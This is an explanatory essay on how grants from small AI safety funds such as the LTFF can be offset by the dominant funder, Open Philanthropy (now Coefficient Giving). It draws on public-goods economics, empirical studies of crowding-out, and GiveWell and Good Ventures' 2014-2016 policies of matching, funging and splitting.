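# How a dominant AI safety funder and small independent funds offset each other's grants

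## How one funder's choice can offset another's grant

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Philanthropists fund much of it, and since the mid-2010s most of their money has come through one organisation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Much smaller funds support the same field and often consider the same applicants, so a grant from one of them does not always leave a project with more money. The large funder may notice the grant and give less. Economists call it crowding-out when one donor's giving causes another to give less. Donors in this field more often call it "funging", from "fungibility", when this happens with gifts to the same project.

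Suppose a small fund gives $50,000 to a team of researchers, and the large funder, which would otherwise have given the same amount, keeps its money. The team has the same budget and does the same work either way. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a paper for the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, gives a similar hypothetical example. A charity can make good use of $100, and a donor named Brilliant Benefactor will make sure it gets that amount. If Gracious Giver contributes $50, the charity still ends up with $100, so the effect of that contribution depends entirely on what Brilliant Benefactor does with the $50 left over.

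### The funders

Open Philanthropy, the dominant AI safety funder, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures is still its largest source of money, but no longer the only one. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from other donors across all its causes in 2024, and more than twice that in about the first ten months of 2025.

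The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the small fund mentioned most often. It collected donations from the public and made small grants, mostly on AI risk. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaker that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023), by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (posting as Linch and calebp), who both worked on the fund, reports that the LTFF paid out about $12 million in 2022. Its managers have since stepped back and closed it (*Closing the LTFF*). Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, so a $50,000 grant is ordinary.

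For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund was a second very large funder. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the fund ended when the exchange failed that November.

### Bars, gaps and marginal dollars

A *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar, or the lowest score, at which a funder will make a grant. In global health the bar can be a number, which Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* puts at roughly one year of healthy life for every $50. For grants meant to make a global catastrophe less likely, individual estimates are much less reliable, and the organisation relies more on ranking grants against one another.

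A funder that pays for the best opportunities first will raise its bar for funding when it finds more good ones and lower it when it has more money. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, and both organisations lowered their bars, as *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* recounts. A $50,000 gift is far too small to have that effect.

*Room for more funding* is the amount a project can still use well. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* gives an example in which two charities can each use $10,000 this year and two donors have $10,000 each. If the donors choose at random without coordinating, half the time they pick the same charity, which then gets twice what it can use while the other gets nothing.

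The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the gift. The *marginal dollar* is the last one a project receives, and it usually does less good than the average dollar. GiveWell (2021) imagines a charity that could spend $1 million on mosquito nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and then another $2 million in places with less malaria, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 a life, but the relevant cost for a donor who gives after the first million has arrived is $8,000.

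### What a gift is worth

Let *p* be the value of a further dollar to the project. Let *b* be the value of the dominant funder's next-best dollar, meaning the one it would spend elsewhere if it had one more to spend. The *offset rate*, *r*, is the amount by which the dominant funder cuts its gift to the project for each dollar that someone else gives. After a gift of one dollar the project is better off by 1 − *r* dollars, and the dominant funder has *r* dollars to use elsewhere. So the gift is worth

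(1 − *r*)*p* + *rb*

per dollar. Take *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, in whatever unit of good the donor prefers, and apply it to the $50,000 grant:

| Response of the dominant funder | *r* | Change in the project's budget | Change in its spending elsewhere | Value per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full offset | 1 | $0 | +$50,000 | 8 |
| Half offset | 0.5 | +$25,000 | +$25,000 | 9 |
| No response | 0 | +$50,000 | $0 | 10 |
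| One-to-one match | −1 | +$100,000 | −$50,000 | 12 |

When the offset is full, the small fund loses a fifth of the value it hoped for. In effect it has made a grant to the dominant funder's next-best project, so little is lost if that project is nearly as good. GiveWell describes much the same effect to its own donors, using an example in which it has $15 million to direct. A vitamin A programme needs $5 million, and a slightly less cost-effective bed-net programme needs $20 million. Someone who gives $50 to the vitamin A programme in practice moves $50 of GiveWell's money to bed nets.

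The formula can also be written as *p* − *r*(*p* − *b*), so the offset rate *r* matters less the closer *p* and *b* are, and not at all when they are equal. This is the core of Todd's (2021) case for small donors in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*. Someone who gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, either adds $1,000 to its budget or frees $1,000 for Open Philanthropy to grant elsewhere. Todd thought the two were about equally good, since the last dollar to the centre and the last dollar to some other grantee should both be near the bar.

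A match has the opposite effect. The small fund's dollar draws in a dollar from the dominant funder, which would otherwise have gone to a use worth *b*. Treating the matching dollar as free gives a total of 20 in the example above, but the correct total is 12. A matched gift is better than an unmatched one only if *p* is larger than *b*. With *p* = 6 and *b* = 8, an unmatched dollar is worth 6 and a matched one only 4, because the match takes the dominant funder's dollar away from a better use.

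GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) contains a case with the same structure. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, or 0.1 per dollar. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, or 0.05 per dollar. With *r* = −1, each dollar the charity spends saves a net 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives, so its $5,000 saves 750. GiveWell's earlier methods gave $10 per life when they counted everyone's costs equally and $7.50 when they discounted the government's costs by half. Counting only the charity's costs, and subtracting the lives the government's money would otherwise have saved, gives about $6.67.

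### Whose next-best dollar

The loss from full offset was small in the worked example because *b* was set close to *p*, but it can be larger, as GiveWell's malaria grants show. In *The fungibility question*, GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would replace its funding in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It values the other uses of such a funder's money at about 14% of the value of the malaria medicine. If we treat those chances as offset rates and leave out government money, a grant in Sokoto keeps about 83% of its face value and a grant in Togo keeps about 44%.

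For a small AI safety fund, the ratio of *b* to *p* depends on how far it trusts the dominant funder's judgement. If it thinks highly of the next grant on the dominant funder's list, offset loses little value. If it thinks that grant is worth only 2, a fully offset gift to a project worth 10 is worth 2, and a matched one is worth 18. Flynn-Do's model, by contrast, treats donors who want to maximise impact as a single agent with one budget and one set of estimates, so any outside gift to a project above the shared bar is worth exactly the bar. Flynn-Do admits that real funders disagree about cost-effectiveness and do not all see the same opportunities, so there is no true common bar. That seems right, and it means there is no neutral value of *b*, so each donor has to use their own in the formula.

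No one observes *r* directly, either. GiveWell calls its probabilities subjective guesses, though it has sometimes checked them by looking back at programmes it turned down to see how many went ahead on other money. That is about the best test available, but it provides little information about the next grant. Flynn-Do also points out that a funder may refuse to cover a whole budget, in which case another donor's gift can draw in the funder's money. Or a funder may not respond at all, leaving a project with more than it can use. The offset rate is then zero, but this doesn't help the small fund because *p* has collapsed.

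Even *b* can be unclear to people who deal with the dominant funder regularly. When Open Philanthropy offered to match gifts to the LTFF in 2023, a commenter asked what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the matching money. Parikh replied that he did not have a great sense of this, but he took the offer and Open Philanthropy's earlier large grants to the fund as some evidence that it thought its alternatives were worse.

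### Freed money that waits

So far the dominant funder has spent the freed money promptly. If it holds on to it for years, *b* has to be multiplied by some factor *s*, the share of the value that survives the wait, and the gift is worth (1 − *r*)*p* + *rsb*. The factor can be above 1. Investments grow, and a funder may find better projects later than it can find today. But if the money goes out too late to do any good, or never, *s* is zero and a fully offset gift really is worthless. (A match looks better in that case, since it pulls out money that would have sat idle: with *s* = 0 the matched dollar in the example is worth the full 20.)

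This was a concern in 2021, when Todd estimated that effective altruist donors were giving away only about 1% of their available capital each year. He thought that rate was too low even for a patient philanthropist.

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* estimates *s* for Open Philanthropy's global health money, not its AI safety money. The model assumes that a large funder spends a fixed fraction *f* of its starting capital each year, and that money has no use once artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, arrives. If AGI arrives in *t* years, *s* is the share of its capital the funder has spent by then, which is *ft*, or 1 if *ft* is more than 1. With forecasts that gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, *s* was about 0.55. With a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, it was about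 0.35.

In the worked example, those figures cut the value of a fully offset gift from 8 to 4.4 or 2.8. A project worth 5 that the dominant funder would never fund then becomes the better choice, and the post advises small donors to consider projects a little below the large funder's bar. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the post says the spending rate behind them rests on some data and a lot of intuition. It describes the effect as real but probably smaller than the model suggests. Letting the funder spend faster during a slow transition after AGI raised the result by only about five percentage points.

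### Gifts to a fund, and donors who stop giving

If the dominant funder also supports a small fund directly, it may offset a public donation before the fund makes any grants. Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Linch and calebp acknowledged that, under the fixed grants Open Philanthropy made at the time, an extra dollar from the public could mean a dollar less from Open Philanthropy, which would then spend that dollar on its other projects.

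The two offsets compound. Suppose the dominant funder cuts its support for the fund by 50 cents for every dollar the public gives, and cuts its own grants to the fund's projects at the same rate. A dollar the fund spends is worth 9, as in the table, so the donor's dollar is worth half of 9 plus half of 8, or 8.5. If the dominant funder instead cuts its support for the fund by a full dollar for every dollar the public gives, the donor's dollar is worth 8, no matter how original the fund's choice of projects is, because the fund has no more to spend than before.

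People also use "crowding out" for a slower effect that the formula does not cover, in which donors give less, or stop, because they believe a rich funder has everything in hand. These small donors are responding to the dominant funder, and no particular grant need prompt them. In a comment under Todd's article, someone who ran a small organisation complained that talk of effective altruism having "loads of money" had made it harder to raise funds, because prospective donors assumed that nobody needed them. This affected organisations that Open Philanthropy did not support, rather than those it already funded in full. That is one fundraiser's account, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Unlike an offset, which moves money from one project to another, it takes money out of the field when a donor gives up and spends the $50,000 on something else.

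## Economic theory and evidence on displaced giving

Economists analyze displaced giving by treating a charitable project as a *public good*, something that benefits everyone who wants it regardless of who paid. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that when private donors pay for a single public good, moving money from one donor to another leaves the total they give to it unchanged. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved a more general version of this result, which is known as neutrality.

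### Two donors and one project

Suppose donor A has $100 and donor B has $80. Each splits its money between a shared project and other purposes, and cares only about the project's total and the amount it has left over. Suppose also that each donor's satisfaction is the product of those two amounts. If a donor has *w* dollars and the other gives *h*, it chooses its gift *g* to maximise (*w* − *g*)(*g* + *h*). The product is largest when the two factors are equal, so each donor keeps as much as the project receives. Their combined $180 is therefore split equally, with $60 each for A, B and the project, so A gives $40 and B gives $20.

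Now move a dollar from A to B. There is still $180, and each donor still wants to keep as much as the project gets, so the project still gets $60. A gives $39 and B gives $21. Larger transfers work the same way up to a point:

| Case | A has | B has | A gives | B gives | Project's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $80 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| $10 moves from A to B | $90 | $90 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
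| $30 moves from B to A | $130 | $50 | $65 | $0 | $65 |
| An outsider gives $12 | $100 | $80 | $36 | $16 | $64 |

Warr's proof also adds up the donors' budgets, but without the special formula. At given prices, what a contributor keeps depends only on the project's total. Adding the donors' budgets together therefore gives an equation that contains only their combined income. The donors can have quite different tastes, but everyone who gains or loses money must already be giving, and nobody can lose more than they were giving. The third row violates the second condition. B was giving $20 and loses $30, so it stops giving and the total changes.

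The last row matters more for a small fund because such a fund may bring in money from outside, whereas neutrality concerns money moved among existing donors. When an outsider gives $12, A and B cut their gifts by $4 each and the project gains $4, an offset rate of two-thirds. The outside gift makes A and B in effect richer, and they spend part of the gain on the project. If a government had instead raised the $12 by taxing A and B $6 each, they would have cut their gifts by the full $12, which is the textbook case of complete crowding-out.

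When one funder is very large, the theory predicts almost complete crowding-out, even of outside money. A funder that cares only about each project's total funding treats a stranger's dollar to a project as an extra dollar of its own. If it would have given the project two cents of an extra dollar, it cuts its own grant by 98 cents and spends that money elsewhere, so *r* is 0.98. A funder with hundreds of grantees would presumably give very little of an extra dollar to any one of them. On these assumptions, a small fund can hardly add to the budget of any project the dominant funder already supports.

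### Donors who give nothing, enjoy giving or disagree

The dominant funder can cut its grant to a project by at most the amount it would otherwise have given, so it has nothing to cut if it would have given nothing. If it would have given $20,000 and a small fund gives $50,000, the offset rate cannot exceed 0.4. The amount it would have given may differ from what it has given so far, because a project with no grant from it today might have received one next month.

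The theory also has odd consequences for ordinary charity. In the example, A starts with $20 more than B, yet they end up keeping the same amount. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in their literature review *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, cite James Andreoni's result that only the richest person gives anything when there are many potential donors. Bernheim (1986) called the implications of caring only about the total "untenable" and urged economists to look again at why people give. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that donors also get satisfaction, a "warm glow", from the act of giving. If so, someone else's dollar is an imperfect substitute for one's own, and crowding-out is incomplete.

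It is hard to say how much warm glow motivates foundations. Professional grantmakers whose stated aim is to do the most good ought to resemble Warr's donors more than the public does. But a foundation may want credit for an organisation it helped to start, or feel responsible for that organisation's staff, and either motive would make it slower to withdraw when another funder appears.

The analysis is more complicated when donors disagree about projects. Warr noted that his argument does not extend directly to two or more public goods. In *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, Cornes and Itaya (2004) found that voluntary giving typically produces too little of these goods and in the wrong mix. They also extended the neutrality result. They later showed, as Faias and colleagues describe, that it can hold even between donors who never support the same thing, provided that other donors link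 them.

Suppose one small fund supports only a technical lab, another supports only a policy group, and the dominant funder supports both. A donor moves $50,000 from the first fund to the second, so the lab receives $50,000 less and the policy group $50,000 more. The dominant funder then shifts $50,000 from the policy group to the lab, which returns both budgets to their original levels. Specialising therefore does not protect a small fund from being offset if the dominant funder also gives in its specialism. This offsetting does not happen with projects the dominant funder gives nothing to, either because it has never considered them or because it considered them and decided against them.

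### Who moves first

All this assumes that donors choose at the same time, each taking the other's gift as fixed. In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, Varian examined what happens when one donor gives first. In the example above, a donor who can commit first does better by giving less. If B announces that it will give nothing, and A believes it, A gives $50. The project gets $50 instead of $60, but B has $80 left, and its satisfaction rises from 3,600 to 4,000. If A goes first, its best gift is $10. B responds with $35, and the project gets only $45.

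So each donor has a reason to look uninterested, which hurts the project. GiveWell and Good Ventures faced a version of this problem starting in 2014.

Even the original $60 is too low, as giving generally is in Warr's model, because each donor ignores the benefit its gift brings to the other. Suppose A and B agree that A will pay five-ninths of whatever the project gets and B four-ninths. Each would then choose a total of $90. A's satisfaction would rise from 3,600 to 4,500 and B's would stay at 3,600, so a slightly different agreement could leave both better off. Faias and colleagues credit Varian with the general result that two donors can both gain by subsidising each other's gifts. They also cite a 2019 finding by Liu that small matching grants always help someone and hurt no one, provided that everyone involved is already giving.

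The right shares of the cost are hard to set because they depend on how much each donor values the project, and a donor can lower its share by understating its interest. Donors who disagree about what the money would otherwise achieve will also disagree about what split is fair.

### Government grants and charities that stop asking

One laboratory experiment, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, tested Warr's theorem by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. The group's total contribution did not change, as the theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their gifts by less than it predicts. This can happen if those who lost income and those who gained it under-adjusted by about the same amount, so that the errors cancelled out. The experiment therefore only weakly supports a small fund's worry, which is about how far one particular funder will cut back.

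Outside the laboratory, it is hard to measure how much grants displace donations, mainly because the same events attract both. After a hurricane, the government and the public both give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison makes grants appear to encourage donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, from 1985 to 2002. A simple comparison showed donations rising by 2.5 cents for each dollar of government grants. They then used only the differences in grants predicted by the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should affect federal money but not private generosity. By this estimate, donations fell by about 76 cents for each dollar granted.

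They also asked why. A dollar of grants led a charity to spend 14 cents less on fundraising, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.64. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 80 cents, slightly more than the whole fall in donations. The donors themselves had hardly reacted, or had perhaps given a little more. For a $1,000 grant the figures come to:

- $798 less in donations because the charity asked for less;
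- $41 more from donors responding to the grant itself;
- $141 saved on fundraising.

The charity therefore ended up with about $385 more to spend on its work.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.295 and a 95% confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.33. The seniority measures were only moderately good predictors of grants (their F-statistic was 7.13, and economists usually want at least 10), though Andreoni and Payne used a method that copes better with weak predictors. Dropping one type of charity at a time gave estimates between 55 and 77 cents, but adding all environmental charities raised the estimate to $1.26. The finding about fundraising held up better under these changes than the size of the total did.

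Using 0.76 in the offset formula for an AI safety grant would be a mistake. The study measures how a large number of small donors, and the charities that ask them for money, respond to one very large funder, whereas a small fund needs to know how a very large funder responds to it. A research team that applies to three foundations also raises money differently from a food bank that mails appeals to thousands of households.

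The mechanism does seem to carry over, though. A team that gets $50,000 from a small fund may withdraw its application to the dominant funder, or ask for $50,000 less. The dominant funder then gives less without having decided to, and perhaps without knowing about the other grant. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could make grants conditional on charities keeping up their other fundraising. A small fund could set the same condition, but only for grantees that can use the extra money.

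### Winners and losers of UK lottery grants

A better comparison for a small fund would be between similar applicants who did and did not get a grant. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) makes roughly this comparison, using 5,071 applications to a programme that gave UK National Lottery money to charities. Most were decided between 2002 and 2005. About 61% succeeded, and the median award was about £139,000. Assessors scored every application, but the committees that made the decisions did not have to follow the scores, so applicants with similar scores sometimes got different decisions. The study compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed afterwards, both in the full sample and among these marginal cases.

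Winners' incomes rose by just over 20% relative to losers'. For small charities, with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant added about 88 pence to total income over three years and £1.00 over five. These figures would have been near zero if the losers had usually found the same money elsewhere. The five-year estimate is consistent with effects from about 70 pence to £1.30, which rules out full offset but not a modest one.

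The evidence is less clear for charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million. In the full sample, each pound of grant added £1.64 to income over five years, which would mean that grants drew in other money. Among applicants to the same committee meeting whose scores could have led to either decision, the figure was 48 pence after three years and £1.11 after five, both with wide margins of error. Andreoni and colleagues call the evidence for crowding-in suggestive, and it hardly supports a stronger claim. For the largest charities, the grants were too small a share of income to show clearly whether they drew in or displaced other money.

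These applicants resemble a small AI safety fund's applicants more than the American charities do. They asked for money for distinct projects, often new ones, and Andreoni and colleagues think the charities may not have sought other funding for them, which would explain why the grants displaced so little. But in a field with one dominant funder, a project rejected by a small fund has an obvious next place to apply. If the dominant funder would have said yes, a grant from the small fund would have displaced its money. GiveWell has examined whether rejected projects find other funding, on a much smaller scale, by checking what became of programmes it turned down.

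### When the other donor is a foundation

The closest evidence on well-informed funders comes from Canada. Andreoni and Payne (2013) used the annual filings of more than 13,000 charities over up to 15 years. Canadian filings separately report tax-receipted gifts (mostly from individuals), money raised at events, and money from foundations and other charities. Total crowding-out by government grants was between 83% and 98%, again mostly because charities cut back on fundraising.

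With fundraising held constant, individuals gave more when a charity won a government grant, while foundations and other charities gave less. These institutions' cuts accounted for about a third of all the crowding-out. Andreoni and Payne argue that individuals know little about a charity and take the grant as a sign of quality. A foundation, they argue, has already looked at the charity and its accounts, so it mainly learns from the grant that the charity needs its money less.

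That is a reason to expect a positive offset rate when a small fund and the dominant funder both know a project well. However, the split between direct reactions and reduced fundraising is less certain than the totals. The filings do not show how much a charity spent on soliciting each kind of donor, so Andreoni and Payne inferred it by assuming that charities divided their fundraising budgets efficiently. The finding about individuals also changed between versions of the study. The earlier *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, which covered about 6,000 charities, found that grants left individuals' giving largely unchanged, but it too attributed part of the crowding-out to foundations and other charities.

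Andreoni and Payne describe the foundations' cut in giving as a potential loss to the charitable sector. This seems too pessimistic, since a foundation will normally give the freed money to another charity.

### Lead gifts

Sometimes an early gift brings in more money from others. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, describes a rule of thumb among fundraisers for new buildings and other large expansions: get about 30% of the goal from a few big donors before announcing the campaign. If a project is useless until it reaches a certain size, and no single donor will pay for all of it, everyone giving nothing is a stable outcome, because one donor's partial gift would achieve nothing by itself. A large enough first gift removes that outcome by convincing the others that the project will go ahead.

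John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested this theory in a field experiment during a university's capital campaign, published in 2002. Andreoni reports that the experiment confirmed the prediction. Andreoni and colleagues also count Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul's 2011 field experiment on matched fundraising as support for crowding-in.

The argument about fixed costs could apply to a new AI safety organisation that needs a year's budget before it can hire anyone. If three funders would each pay a third but none will go first, a small fund that commits $50,000 may prompt the others to give, in which case its offset rate is negative. A single researcher's stipend has no such threshold. A few funders who know one another can also coordinate directly, unlike the thousands of strangers in a public appeal.

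A lead gift from a large donor that has researched a charity can also signal to others that the charity is good. The Canadian results suggest that this works poorly on foundations, which do their own research. The dominant funder could still learn something from a small fund's grant when the small fund knows the applicant better, for example because one of its managers has worked with them.

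## GiveWell and Good Ventures, 2014–2016: waiting, matching or splitting

In late 2014, Good Ventures planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than GiveWell expected from all its individual donors combined. GiveWell advised both the foundation and the individuals, so it had to decide how one should respond to the other's giving. The charities worked on global health, but Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who did much of the thinking on this question, went on to run Open Philanthropy. GiveWell also published the dollar amounts, so readers can work out how much a small donor's gift really added.

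### The giver's dilemma

Suppose two donors, Alice and Bob, would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to pay, she can spend her money on something else, and the same is true for Bob. Each therefore gains by hiding their plans and waiting. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) proposed that they should instead be honest and pay half each.

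The dilemma depends on Alice and Bob having different plans for the money they save. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment that if they trusted each other's judgement, they wouldn't mind who paid. One could fill the gap and the other could fund whatever they agreed was next best.

Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season rather than waiting until the end of December, when most individuals have given, and then bringing each charity up to its target. GiveWell rejected waiting because a donor who picked one top charity would only have moved Good Ventures' money to the others. Everyone would in effect have been supporting GiveWell's overall allocation, and donors would have had a reason to wait too. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and promised a notice only when a charity looked certain to raise as much as it could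 use well.

A harder case came from a donor who privately told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which helps African governments treat children for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million. The donor, who was keener on SCI, put the maximum at $8.3 million. SCI's total depended on what GiveWell did with the information:

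| GiveWell's response | Money from everyone else | The donor's gift | SCI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the information fully | $5.3m | $1m | $6.3m |
| Compromises | $5.8m | $1m | $6.8m |
| Never learns of the gift | $6.3m | $1m | $7.3m |

GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor accepted this as fair. The other donors' offset rate was therefore one half.

GiveWell averaged the two totals that would have resulted if one side or the other had held the advantage, not the two sides' preferred maximums, which a donor can exaggerate without penalty. David Barry, another commenter, weighted the preferred maximums by how much money each side was bringing. With the real figures, this gave a target of about $6.77 million, but if the donor had asked for $25 million, a $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million.

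The donor still did worse by being honest, since SCI would have received $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet. GiveWell could have prevented this only by ignoring what it knew, which it thought unfair to its other readers. A small AI safety fund that tells the dominant funder about a planned grant is in much the same position.

### Three policies for 2015

By November 2015, GiveWell's top charities could use far more money. Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million, and asked GiveWell to recommend an amount. *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set a limit of 5% of the foundation's available capital for the year, but the limit turned out not to matter. The difficulty was how other donors would react to a very large grant. If Good Ventures filled every gap, GiveWell would stop recommending those charities to individuals. That could cost the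 charities tens of millions of dollars in the short run, and GiveWell feared much larger losses later.

It considered three policies. Suppose a charity has a $10 million gap, and individuals give it either $3 million or $4 million:

| Policy for Good Ventures | Its gift if individuals give $3m | Its gift if individuals give $4m | Charity's total | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: fill whatever gap is left | $7m | $6m | $10m either way | 1 |
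| Matching: give $1 for each $1 | $3m | $4m | $6m or $8m | −1 |
| Splitting: pay half the gap | $5m | $5m | $8m or $9m | 0 |

Funging guarantees the charity its $10 million, and Good Ventures spends no more than it has to that year. But the individuals' fourth million doesn't increase what the charity receives, so they have a reason to stop giving. GiveWell thought most of them would not notice this unprompted, but it did not want recommendations that appealed only to people who misunderstood them. Karnofsky also objected, in the comments under GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), that the freed money would support Good Ventures' whole portfolio, including grants that many of GiveWell's donors were uncomfortable with. For those donors *b* might be very low, even if Good Ventures thought the money would do just as much good elsewhere.

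Matching gives individuals the strongest incentive, but it makes Good Ventures follow their choices. The charity gets only $6 million if individuals give $3 million, and a popular charity could attract more of the foundation's money than a better one. It is also unclear how donors respond. Karnofsky discussed the problem in May 2016 with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), researchers had not settled whether people simply give half as much when someone offers to match them. If they do, the charity gains nothing and the match just moves part of the bill to Good Ventures. (Open Philanthropy did use a match in 2023, for gifts to the LTFF.)

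Good Ventures could not negotiate shares with thousands of individuals. Under splitting, it would commit to what looked like a fair share and keep to it regardless of how much they gave. Each dollar from an individual would then add a full dollar to the charity's total, as long as Good Ventures did not base its share on a forecast of their giving. But the funding gap may stay open, as it does in both cases in the table.

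### The 2015 formula

GiveWell chose splitting, with an exception for the most important gaps. Let *X* be the total of the gaps that it thought Good Ventures must fill. Let *Y* be the total of all the gaps, including those in *X*, that were clearly better uses of money than cash transfers to very poor people and that also suited individual donors. Good Ventures would give the greater of the two amounts

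100% of *X* and 50% of *Y*.

GiveWell had begun ranking separate gaps as well as charities, to allow for diminishing returns. The must-fund gaps were mostly for money that would help a charity develop, for instance by working in a new country. They also included $1 million each for GiveDirectly and SCI, because GiveWell wanted every top charity to get at least that much, as an incentive for others to qualify. To get *Y*, GiveWell added the first eight gaps on its list to half of the ninth:

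| Gap | Size | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World, development (must-fund) | $7.6m | $7.6m |
| Against Malaria Foundation, development (must-fund) | $6.5m | $6.5m |
| GiveDirectly, incentive (must-fund) | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| SCI, incentive (must-fund) | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| GiveDirectly, development (must-fund) | $8.8m | $8.8m |
| Deworm the World, safety margin | $3.2m | $3.2m |
| Against Malaria Foundation, expected needs | $43.8m | $16.3m |
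| SCI, expected needs | $4.9m | $0 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, half of its safety margin | $12.0m | $0 |
| Total | $88.8m | $44.4m |

The must-fund gaps come to $24.9 million. Half of *Y* was $44.4 million, which was larger, so that was the amount GiveWell recommended.

GiveWell chose 50% largely because it did not want to base the share on its forecast of individual giving, or to appear to have done so. If Good Ventures paid 80% because individuals usually gave 20%, and individuals gave less the next year, its share would rise and the policy would become a slower form of funging. GiveWell also thought half was a reasonable share for one committed major donor, with all other donors combined giving the rest. Open Philanthropy was later reluctant, in a related way, to provide most of an AI safety organisation's budget.

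GiveWell did not expect individuals to cover their half that winter. It forecast that they would give about $15 million by the end of January 2016. Even if all of that went to gaps in the table, $29.4 million of *Y* would stay unfilled, and Good Ventures would supply about three-quarters of the money.

Jamie Cassidy proposed in a comment that the foundation pay *X* in full and then half of the rest, which comes to $56.85 million. Martin Randall had assumed GiveWell meant this. Karnofsky replied that individuals should, in the long run, cover half of a pool that included the must-fund gaps, so finding more of those gaps was no reason to change the total. As a result, Good Ventures paid for only about 31% of the suitable gaps outside the must-fund group.

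### Gaps that carry over

Splitting has an offset rate of zero only within a single year. Carl Shulman, whose advice Karnofsky drew on for related questions, pointed out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that the rate rises if a gap left open one year is still there the next. Suppose a charity needs $10 million for work that can wait, and Good Ventures pays half of whatever gap it finds each year. Individuals give only in the first year:

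| | Individuals give $2m | Individuals give $3m |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' gift in year 1 | $5m | $5m |
| Gap carried into year 2 | $3m | $2m |
| Good Ventures' gift in year 2 | $1.5m | $1m |
| Charity's total after two years | $8.5m | $9m |

The extra $1 million from individuals raises the charity's total by only $500,000, so the offset rate is 0.5. If the gap stays open, the rate reaches 0.75 after a third year and 0.875 after a fourth, and approaches 1, the limit Shulman gave for perfect carry-over. If only a fraction *c* of an unfilled gap carries over each year, the long-run rate is *c*/(2 − *c*), or one-third when half carries over. The offset rate rises faster if Good Ventures pays a larger share of the gap, and at 80% it would already be 0.8 in the second year.

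For 2015, GiveWell calculated the Against Malaria Foundation's needs by subtracting the $20.1 million that the charity held or would soon receive from $70.4 million of possible net distributions. If the charity still had $1 million from a donor who gave in 2014, that gift made *Y* $1 million smaller and Good Ventures' total $500,000 smaller. The Against Malaria Foundation bore the whole cut, because Good Ventures' last dollars were going there. GiveWell made some allowance for this problem in GiveDirectly's case, leaving $2 million of that charity's cash out of the calculation for reasons of donor coordination.

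In 2014 GiveWell conceded that a gift might reduce Good Ventures' grant the following year, but it called the link "very indirect and rough" because so much changes from year to year. That is a good answer when the need disappears. If a small AI safety fund pays for a researcher's summer project, for example, no gap is left for anyone to fill in the autumn. But the answer is weaker when the gift sits in an organisation's reserves, where next year's funders will see it.

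### An economist's assessment

Ali had not come across splitting before GiveWell described it, but thought it defensible. Good Ventures would move first and in public, so individuals would know how much was left for them to raise, and nobody would have to negotiate with each donor. He also expected donors to recognize funging eventually, because people in experiments respond slowly to changed incentives but gradually move towards what the theory predicts.

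But moving first can leave the project with less money, as in Varian's model. A foundation that splits commits to giving less than it could, which leaves good work unfunded unless individuals provide the rest.

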